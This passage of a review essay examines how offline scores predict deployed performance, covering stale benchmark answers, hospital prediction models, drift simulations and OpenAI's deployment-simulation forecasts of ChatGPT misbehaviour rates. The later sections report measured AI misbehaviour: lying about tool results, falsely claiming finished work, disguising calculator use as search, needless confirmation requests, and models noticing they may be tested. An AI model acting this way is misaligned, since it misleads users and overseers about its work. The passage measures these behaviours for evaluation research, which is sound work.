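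The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller, because most questions have stable answers. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the benchmark marked wrong on 23% of the questions whose answers can change. Those questions are a fifth of the total, so the model lost about 4.5 points overall. On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives a loss of only 0.4 points. Models also receive undeserved credit for repeating outdated answers. Subtracting that credit from the loss leaves GPT-4o-mini's TruthfulQA score about three points too low.

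Outdated answers can also change a ranking, because some models have more current knowledge than others. The table gives the percentage of BoolQ's roughly 450 changeable questions on which two models agreed with each set of answers.

| Model | Agreement with stored answers | Agreement with current answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1% | 63.8% |

Llama led by 11 points on the stored answers but trailed by 6 on the current ones. The method may partly explain this reversal. Jiang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B to determine when the web search had found enough information, and GPT-4o-mini to extract answers from the results, so the reference answers may contain some of those models' mistakes.

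This kind of error is mostly absent from Thomas and colleagues' backtests. Their news questions, for example, state the date on which they are supposedly asked, so an answer that was right in 2012 remains right. A team that reruns a 2019 test on a new model doesn't have this protection, so it needs to check the stored answers as well as the age of the questions. Outdated answers can make even a model that has never seen the test score too low.

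## Field studies: predictive models before and after deployment

Unlike backtests, field studies can include faults in a live data feed and the decisions people make because of a prediction, but not all of them observe a model in use. In the most direct design, researchers score a live model on the predictions it made. They may run the model silently or show staff its output, which is closer to normal use but makes the results harder to interpret.

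Researchers also use two weaker designs, in which they don't observe deployment. In one, they run an old model on archived records from later years. The records contain real change over time, but nobody acted on the predictions, and someone may have corrected errors in the archive that a live feed would have contained. In the other, they score a model at another site. The result can show a buyer that a published score doesn't apply to a particular hospital, but it doesn't show how performance at either site changes over time.

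### Changed patients or changed data

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model that estimated each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017, tested it on archived records from July 2019 to June 2020, and ran it live in a silent deployment at the University of Michigan's hospital from July 2020 to June 2021. They then extracted the live year's records from the archive and ran the same model on those too.

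| Data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, archive | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, archive | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The extra extraction splits the fall in AUC into an effect of time and an effect of the data pipeline:

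0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016.

AUC rose slightly when the researchers used archived data for both years. For the same patients, AUC was 0.016 lower with the live feed than with the archive. Hospital staff often revise records later, for example by changing the dates of a medication, so the archive can differ from what the model received on the day. When the researchers replaced the live medication history with the archived version, AUC over the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787.

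The total fall of 0.011 could easily be due to chance, with a 95% interval from −0.033 to 0.056. Ötles and colleagues resampled each dataset separately, even when two datasets contained the same patients. Resampling each patient's two scores together would probably have given a more precise estimate of the pipeline's effect, because the scores had a correlation of 0.9.

Most of the rise in the Brier score came with the change of year. Both years' scores were very high for an infection that only 0.7% of patients developed. Predicting 0.7% for every patient would have scored about 0.007. The researchers used the highest predicted risk from each stay, and a Brier score of 0.163 implies that this was typically around 0.4 for patients who never became infected. The model could rank patients, but its output was not usable as a probability in either year.

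They also compared each live month with the same month a year earlier and found significant differences only in March and May. There were about 16 infections a month, and scaling up the yearly intervals suggests that a monthly difference had to reach about 0.17 to be significant. The other months are therefore only weak evidence of stability.

### Later silent trials

Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, report monthly results from Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. Their model predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay for more than three days. Its predictions were correct for 88% of the 302 test patients but only 77.6% of the 1,052 live admissions from January to June 2024. The researchers call the results consistent, but the gap is more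 than four times its standard error.

A change in the mix of patients explains little of this drop. The published accuracies imply that short stays made up about a quarter of the test set and 37% of live admissions. But accuracy also fell within both groups, from 79% to 70% on short stays and from 91% to 82% on long ones. If accuracy in each group had stayed at its test-set level, overall accuracy on live admissions would have been about 87%.

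Performance seems to have been steady over the six months. The paper gives the deployed average as 77.6 ± 2.1 points but doesn't explain the ± figure. If it is the standard deviation between months, it is smaller than the 3.2 points that chance alone would produce with about 175 patients a month. In that case, no month can have been above 82%. A drop that is present from the first month and then stays constant suggests a difference between the test data and the live data rather than gradual drift during deployment. The offline score would then have been wrong about average performance and given no indication of how much performance varied from month to month.

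*From prediction to practice* reports a smaller drop in a 13-month silent trial of a model that predicts missed MRI appointments. The model's AUC was 0.65 in validation and 0.61 on 5,882 live appointments. Since guessing gives 0.5, the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over chance. Its most predictive input was the label "None Given" for the appointment's reason. The share of appointments with that label fell from 13–15% in 2015–2019 to 5–6% by the time the hospital began acting on the predictions. A change in how clerks fill in a form can therefore weaken a model even if patients behave as before.

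The offline score was a better guide to live performance for a model that predicts death after surgery. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* reports a statistically significant but modest fall in AUC in the live test. The original data included outpatients, while the live test covered inpatients. Outpatients rarely die after surgery, so the model can easily rank them below inpatients who do. Removing outpatients could therefore lower AUC even without any change over time.

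### The Epic sepsis models

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and that Epic disputed the study.

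This result is poor evidence about drift, though it is often used as a warning about deployment, because Epic's figure came from other hospitals and a different definition of sepsis. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

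Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites. In live use, the AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

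The offline score therefore predicted the level of live performance fairly well, though it was too low for two of the four systems. One likely reason is that the tests and the live studies now measured nearly the same thing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version as locally trained on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and the live study used that definition too. But Epic's three test sites don't provide a before-and-after comparison for each of the four systems, and the live study doesn't report monthly results, so it can't show how much performance varied over time.

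All four systems kept the first version running silently after switching to the second. Both versions therefore scored the same patients, which provides evidence on how they rank. The second version had the higher AUC at all four systems, while the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

Despite the model's good AUC, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the model had a blood count. A hospital that counted those patients as missed would find a lower detection rate.

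The choice of scoring unit can affect results more than drift does in most of these studies. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 when each hospital visit counted once. It was 0.76 when every prediction counted separately and the model had to identify patients who would develop sepsis at any later point in their stay. A team that compared one figure before launch with the other afterwards would see a drop of 0.14 caused entirely by the change in calculation.

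### Old models run on later records

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated thousands of deployments to study how models age. They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and four standard types of model. For each of the 128 combinations, they repeated the following steps 20,000 times:

1. Choose a random launch date and train the model on the year before it.
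2. Measure its mean squared error on test data from around the launch date.
3. Measure its error again after a randomly chosen delay.
4. Divide the later error by the first one.

The researchers report degradation in 91% of the combinations. Sometimes the median error hardly changed while the gap between good and bad runs widened, so checking only the median would have missed the problem. Other models' errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle. On one dataset, a neural network failed abruptly after about a year of good results, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate.

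The 91% figure is less general than it looks. Fifteen of the datasets come from American airports and eleven from shares in the same stock index, so many of them probably changed together. Share prices also tend to exaggerate ageing on this measure, because if a price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, the squared error quadruples.

Vela and colleagues found that some models failed on data that looked stable. This suggests that obvious signs of drift, such as a change in the average outcome, are a poor guide to which model will fail. They argue that it also shows ageing is distinct from drift in the data, but a frozen model's expected error can change only if the cases change.

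*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on emergency visits from 2016–2017 on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over the later years, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The original bed error was unrealistically small because fitting a model usually brings its predicted total close to the actual total in the training data. Still, a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed a serious problem for staff who plan beds. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, which the six-year average partly hides.

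Rahman and Tabassum used archived data to simulate nine years of deployment for a credit risk model. They trained the model on loans issued from mid-2007 to 2009, then tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They tracked AUC and calibration error, and compared four ways of maintaining the model. The last column adds the average yearly changes in both measures.

| Maintenance | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Average yearly change |
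|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retrained every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Updated only after marked drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Yearly recalibration brought predicted probabilities closer to actual default rates on average, but made performance less steady. Updating only after marked drift gave the steadiest results and required one retraining instead of nine. The researchers probably overestimated this advantage, because they chose the update thresholds using results from the same nine years. The preprint also contains stray file markers, which suggests careless editing.

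Rahman and Tabassum's 95% interval for the unmaintained model's average yearly change runs from 0.033 to 0.078, which excludes the measured value of 0.032. They calculated it by drawing single years at random, so 2011 might follow 2017. The changes between years paired this way were mostly larger than the real yearly changes. The interval is therefore useless as an error bar, but it suggests that consecutive years resembled each other more than randomly paired years did, as they would under correlated drift.

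### Delays, alerts and updates

In the field, the outcomes needed to check a model's predictions may arrive late. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If a model predicts death within six months, a team checking it in July can fully score only the predictions made in January or earlier.

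The outcomes known first may also be unrepresentative. If a team scored the Great Ormond Street model only on discharged patients, short stays would be overrepresented in the latest week's results. The live model was less accurate for short stays, so its recent performance would look worse than it was until the other children went home. The loan simulation unrealistically avoids the wait for outcomes by recalibrating on those from the previous year, when a real lender wouldn't yet know which of that year's loans would default.

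Bansak and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their work on placing asylum seekers, where the final outcome takes two periods to appear. They use an older group to learn how early outcomes predict final ones, then use a newer group's early outcomes to estimate its missing final ones. A model trained this way had a lower mean squared error than one trained only on the older group. A monitoring team could estimate missing outcomes the same way, but it would be assuming that the link between early and final outcomes hadn't changed.

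When doctors see a model's alerts, their responses can also change the recorded outcomes used to evaluate it. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without any alerts, and the model flags 60 of them, a detection rate of 60%. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the flagged patients, the records show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40, so its measured detection rate falls to 50%. Alerts can also raise the measured rate. The standard definition counts a patient as possibly infected only if doctors order cultures and give antibiotics, and an alert may prompt both. If this adds 20 flagged patients to the recorded sepsis cases, and the alerts prevent no cases, the measured rate rises to 80 out of 120, or 67%.

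Wong and colleagues considered this risk in the 2026 study and found that sepsis rates after the switch matched historical rates. This check is useful because, if alerts affect only flagged patients and prevent as many recorded cases as they add, both the number of cases and the detection rate stay the same. The earlier model had also produced alerts, so the switch probably changed doctors' behaviour less than a first launch would have.

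In recommender systems, the live model can also bias later offline tests. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems*, studied the professional network Viadeo, which suggests skills for users to add to their profiles. The offline test removes a skill from a profile and checks whether an algorithm would recommend it. They tested two fixed lists of five skills over 201 days, during which Viadeo ran two recommendation campaigns. The score rose by more than 25% for the list of skills Viadeo recommended most and fell by 33% for the list of popular skills it hadn't recommended.

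Neither list had changed. Users had added the recommended skills, which made those skills more common in the test data. A team comparing its current recommender with a new one would therefore tend to favour the current one. Reweighting 20 skills towards their earlier frequencies largely stabilised the first list's score, but stabilising the second list's score required reweighting more skills.

Updates create a different problem, because a hospital's performance record may combine results from several models. The four health systems avoided this by running the old sepsis model alongside the new one. A team that retrains its model can likewise keep a frozen copy for comparison. In the hospital-admission simulation, retraining every six months raised the mean AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave 0.892. A team that looked only at the retrained model's scores could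 not tell whether they rose because of the updates or because the cases had become easier.

### Which results get published

Ötles and colleagues observe that few researchers report how their models perform live. The published cases may be unusual, since a dramatic failure of a widely sold product is more newsworthy than a small change in a local model. Suppose deployed AUC is on average 0.01 below the offline score, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between hospitals. If only hospitals with a drop above 0.05 publish, about one in six will publish, and their average drop will be 0.07.

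Selection can also hide failures, because developers have little reason to publicise bad results and a hospital may abandon a model after a poor silent trial without writing about it. Selection can therefore bias the evidence in either direction, and nobody can tell from the published studies alone which effect is stronger. Hospitals would provide a fairer estimate if they registered every deployment in advance and published each result.

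### Offline intervals as forecasts

None of these studies issued an interval for deployed performance in advance and then checked how often it contained the actual result. Ötles et al. and Wong et al. calculated their intervals for live results afterwards. The two-hospital worst-case estimate by Subbaswamy et al. was closer to a forecast, but it didn't cover a later period.

As a rough substitute, each model's offline 95% interval can be used to forecast its later average. The length-of-stay interval below is derived from the 302 test patients, and the other intervals are published.

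| Model and measure | Offline interval | Later average | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital infection, AUC | 0.744–0.815 | 0.767 | Yes |
| Hospital infection, Brier score | 0.161–0.165 | 0.189 | No, worse |
| Length of stay, accuracy | 0.84–0.92 | 0.776 | No, worse |
| Emergency admission, AUC | 0.853–0.868 | 0.875 | No, better |
| Emergency admission, accuracy | 0.807–0.821 | 0.830 | No, better |

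Five results from three models are too few to establish a success rate, and the emergency figures come from a simulation whose offline scores used training data. Still, one would expect misses in both directions from intervals that don't account for changes after launch.

A proper check would need many deployments. If 95% intervals contained the actual value only 90% of the time, at least 19 out of 20 would still contain it in 39% of checks of 20 deployments. The deployments would also have to be reasonably independent, unlike twenty hospitals in the same flu season.

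## Forecasts checked after release: deployed language models

The field studies compared offline scores with live results only after the fact. For ChatGPT, OpenAI registered predictions first and then compared them with live traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used conversations with one model to predict how often its successor would misbehave. The study measures performance as a failure rate, such as the number of replies in 100,000 that contain invented facts. Each forecast is a single rate without a range, so the comparison mainly tests how well the forecasts predict the size of the failure rate and the ranking of successive models. The study's weekly rates provide some evidence about how much failure rates vary.

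### How deployment simulation works

Many safety evaluations use prompts that someone wrote or chose because they tend to cause trouble. Deployment simulation instead uses a random sample of what people have recently asked:

1. Sample conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply under conditions as close to live use as possible.
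3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each tracked kind, and have a language model count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to live conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a student asked the old model three physics questions. The simulation keeps the first two questions and the old model's answers, then has the new model answer the third. In live use, the new model would have answered all three, and its answers might have changed what the student asked next. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

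They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included lying about a tool's results and falsely claiming to have finished work.

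### When the forecasts were fixed

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, and say this was before GPT-5.4's release. But their measurement window, which was supposed to start seven days after release, ran from March 12 to March 26. This implies a release on March 5, so they may have registered the forecasts a day after it, though live results could hardly have influenced them by then.

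After OpenAI released the model, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They first looked at the live results on April 21, so the main forecasts were fixed before anyone on the team knew the outcomes, though not before the release.

They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first assumed that GPT-5.4's live rates would match GPT-5.2's, much like using the latest score in the backtests. The second used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating earlier models' scores on these prompts to their live rates, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's live rate. They had only three models to fit each line to, so this baseline is fragile. For help with non-violent crime, it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate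 was 11.4.

The table gives p-values for the hypothesis that the simulation is more accurate. To calculate them, the researchers took the differences in error for all the categories and reversed their signs in every possible combination. Each p-value is the share of combinations in which the simulation did at least as well as it actually did.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
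|---|---|---|
| Registered March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers made the corrections after seeing the results, so they don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmed. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Another error had weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline. In the only comparison that used the original March forecasts, the simulation didn't significantly beat either baseline.

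### How close the predicted rates were

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The error is the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast that is twice or half the actual rate has an error of 2.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Simulation error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
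| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
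| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior 21-fold. It was much better at predicting how often models lie about tools, where it correctly forecast a threefold increase.

Over all 20 categories, the simulation and the no-change forecast both had a median error of about 1.5, and the simulation was closer in 11. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and live rates on a logarithmic scale, with forecasts for three models pooled together. Most of that correlation probably comes from stable differences between categories, since fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change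 forecast.

The p-values use a different measure of error, which gives more weight to common behaviours. For a predicted rate p and K cases in N replies, the loss per reply is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

For a rare behaviour with live rate r and forecast rate p, the forecast's loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast by about r log(r/p) − (r − p). Per 100,000 replies, the excess is 105 for fabricated facts, 73 for calculator hacking and 2.5 for extremism. A 2.5-fold miss on a common behaviour therefore adds more to the loss than a 21-fold miss on a rarer one. Without fabricated facts, the simulation's average loss would have been lower than that of the no-change forecast. The overall result depends heavily on a few categories, and another measure of error might have favoured a different forecast.

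### Predicting the direction of change

A team deciding whether to release a model may care less about exact rates than about whether each kind of misbehaviour will be more common in the new model than in the old one. When live rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, including those without Challenging Prompts, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

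The 13 cases come from three releases, two of which were analyzed retrospectively. For GPT-5.4 alone, the counts were 4 of 4 and 2 of 4. A forum post by the researchers, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the same figure but doesn't mention that the simulation failed to beat the no-change forecast.

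Challenging Prompts also got three of the 13 cases wrong because no model failed any of its extremism prompts. This left the scores tied at zero, and a tie counted as a wrong prediction. Across changes of all sizes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The ties therefore account for most of the simulation's lead, though they also reveal a weakness in Challenging Prompts, since a test that no model fails can't detect a change.

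Restricting the comparison to large changes also favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast by definition has an error of at least 1.5-fold in those cases. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed this much, but in only 3 of the 9 others. Before release, a team would know which changes the simulation predicts, but not which categories will change this much. In eight categories, the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by at least 1.5-fold, and it was closer than the no-change forecast in four of them.

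The directional predictions are more reliable because they compare two simulated rates, one for each model. If the simulation misses half of all harassment for both models, the direction of the change can still be right. The same idea could improve the predicted level. A forecaster could multiply the old model's live rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates:

forecast = old live rate × (new simulated rate / old simulated rate).

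For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54 per 100,000, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. Across the nine categories with published figures, it reduces the median error from 1.49 to 1.24, compared with 1.38 for the no-change forecast. This calculation covers only nine categories and was made after the outcomes were known, so it needs testing on a later release.

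### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation

The forecast could be wrong because GPT-5.4's users asked different things from GPT-5.2's, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of live use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Let r(X→Y) be the simulated rate when model X answers conversations from model Y's deployment, and r(X) the live rate. Then

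r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the difference between the simulated and live environments. The two effects can partly cancel, for example if old conversations raise the predicted rate and the simulated environment lowers it.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and live environments. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so these differences must account for at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live system. They have since changed that software.

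Changes in the inputs weren't the main cause of the worst forecasts in this test, although OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes changes in users' prompts as a major concern for the method. Similarly, the model in the hospital infection study lost more accuracy because of the live data feed than because of the change of year.

But the test covered only a short time and two similar products. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 11 to January 31, 40 to 105 days before the GPT-5.4 measurements.

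Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, a new tool could lead users to make requests that don't appear in any old conversation.

The distinction between inputs and environment is also less clear in practice than in the formula. A chatbot receives each user's message along with standing instructions from its developer, called a system prompt. If the developer rewrites the system prompt, the model's full input changes even though users ask the same things.

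The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to anticipate. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, the researchers instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. They then used a third model to classify runs as real or simulated. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked this extra information and 49.5% when it had it. Random guessing would give 50%.

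### Variation from week to week

Williams and colleagues also compared how much misbehaviour rates varied within one model's deployment and between adjacent deployments. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger, but above the 75th percentile the variation between deployments was larger, so the largest changes came with a new model. They left out GPT-5.4, for which they had only two weeks of data.

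This helps explain why the no-change forecast did so well. If the rate of a typical behaviour varies more from week to week than from one model to the next, the old model's average is a reasonable estimate of the new model's average. The simulation is more useful for the few behaviours whose rates change a lot with a new model.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from OpenAI's changes to system prompts and other settings rather than from users, and some comes from chance. If the weekly rates come from the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations, spread evenly over 14 weeks, each week has about 14,000. A behaviour with a steady rate of 20 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week on average, and weekly counts of one or five would be unremarkable. The researchers dropped weeks with unusually small samples, but that doesn't remove this noise.

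A predicted rate can match the average over the whole window and still look wrong over a short period, as model A's offline score did in the invented example at the start. The GPT-5.4 test covers only two weeks, so some of its errors may reflect those two weeks rather than the model's longer-run rates. A predicted range based on past weekly variation would be more useful than a single rate to a team that has to plan for bad weeks.

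The variation also affects which conversations to sample. Williams and colleagues used long windows to cover a wide range of uses and seasons, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. A company with millions of conversations a day can draw a large sample from one week, so the main risk of a short window is that the week is unusual. Recent traffic is better if changes persist until the new model's release. If they fade within days, or if the release coincides with the start of a school year, a longer window or the same season a year earlier may work better. OpenAI could test these options on past releases by grading one set of simulated replies and varying the weight given to each week.

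### Forecasts from much older conversations

The researchers tested a much longer gap by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a dataset that Seegmiller and Preum used to study changes in prompts. The predicted live rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower live rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

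The two sources differ in more than age. WildChat's users had volunteered their conversations, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also reports that about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The increase from 1.75 to 2.44 therefore reflects different users and simpler conversations as well as older data.

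Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by their rates on the old WildChat conversations and again by their rates in live use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so the WildChat rankings partly matched the live ones but were not reliable enough to separate models with similar rates.

They also report that errors were about 37 times larger for six categories involving tools and longer tasks than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold over eight categories that include those six. They found that 95% of all predictions were within about 11-fold of the live rate, so the factor of 37 probably comes from a few very large errors, and the typical error on these categories must be much smaller. Still, it makes sense that conversations recorded before such tools were common would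 be a poor guide to how models misuse them.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI has since included simulated rates in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI based the forecasts in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on GPT-5.4 conversations and warned of significant biases in some estimates. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's live rates, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

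The published harassment forecast was 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But the two models did not differ significantly on harassment in the July simulation, so most of the sixfold gap must come from the change in measurement. To check a forecast fairly, a developer has to keep the original grading procedure and run it on live traffic, even after adopting a better one.

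The newer simulation seems more faithful. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most errors were small enough to be due to chance. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content at about the same overall rate as GPT-5.5, with a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content and a similar decrease in disallowed mental health responses. These were the only two statistically significant changes, at a threshold that would produce about one false alarm per ten categories.

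OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. If the tasks are independent, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Among tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI cautions that internal coding tasks differ from outside use, so the result is better evidence of how the two models rank inside the company than of the rates of serious misaligned actions among customers.

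### What the rates can't show

The GPT-5.4 study covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with attached files. A forecast that is accurate for the traffic studied could therefore be wrong for a company that uses the model to process documents.

The same automated grader produced both the predicted and the live rates, so a close match doesn't show that either is correct. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies are harmful, and the grader flags all of them but also flags one in 2,000 harmless replies. The measured rate is then about 60 per 100,000. If the true rate of harm triples, the measured rate rises only to about 80, and a forecast of 60 still looks good. For deceptive behaviour, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal its intentions.

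Rare behaviours are even harder to forecast, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure any that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Tests that deliberately look for such failures are still necessary, though they can't show how often the failures will occur.

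The search for unknown behaviours has a similar threshold. Williams and colleagues calculated that a new kind of misbehaviour with a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 would almost certainly appear at least ten times in their 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They found none, but the calculation assumes that their automated search detects anything that appears ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is that the search found calculator hacking, in hindsight, in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

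### Checks by other groups

OpenAI built the simulation, chose the categories and holds the live data, so a test by another organisation would be valuable. Outsiders can make forecasts from WildChat, but they can check them only if a developer publishes live rates. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four laboratories. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented scenarios, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the two offline methods agree, but neither ranking was compared with live misbehaviour at the other laboratories.

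Other developers already collect some of the necessary data. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran automated classifiers on 10% of daily live traffic, about 8,000 agent runs, to measure how common each kind of misbehaviour was. It also compared two Claude models and found that the newer one had lower rates of some kinds of misbehaviour but not all. A team with such records could replay earlier tasks through its next model, register the predicted rates, and repeat the measurement after release.
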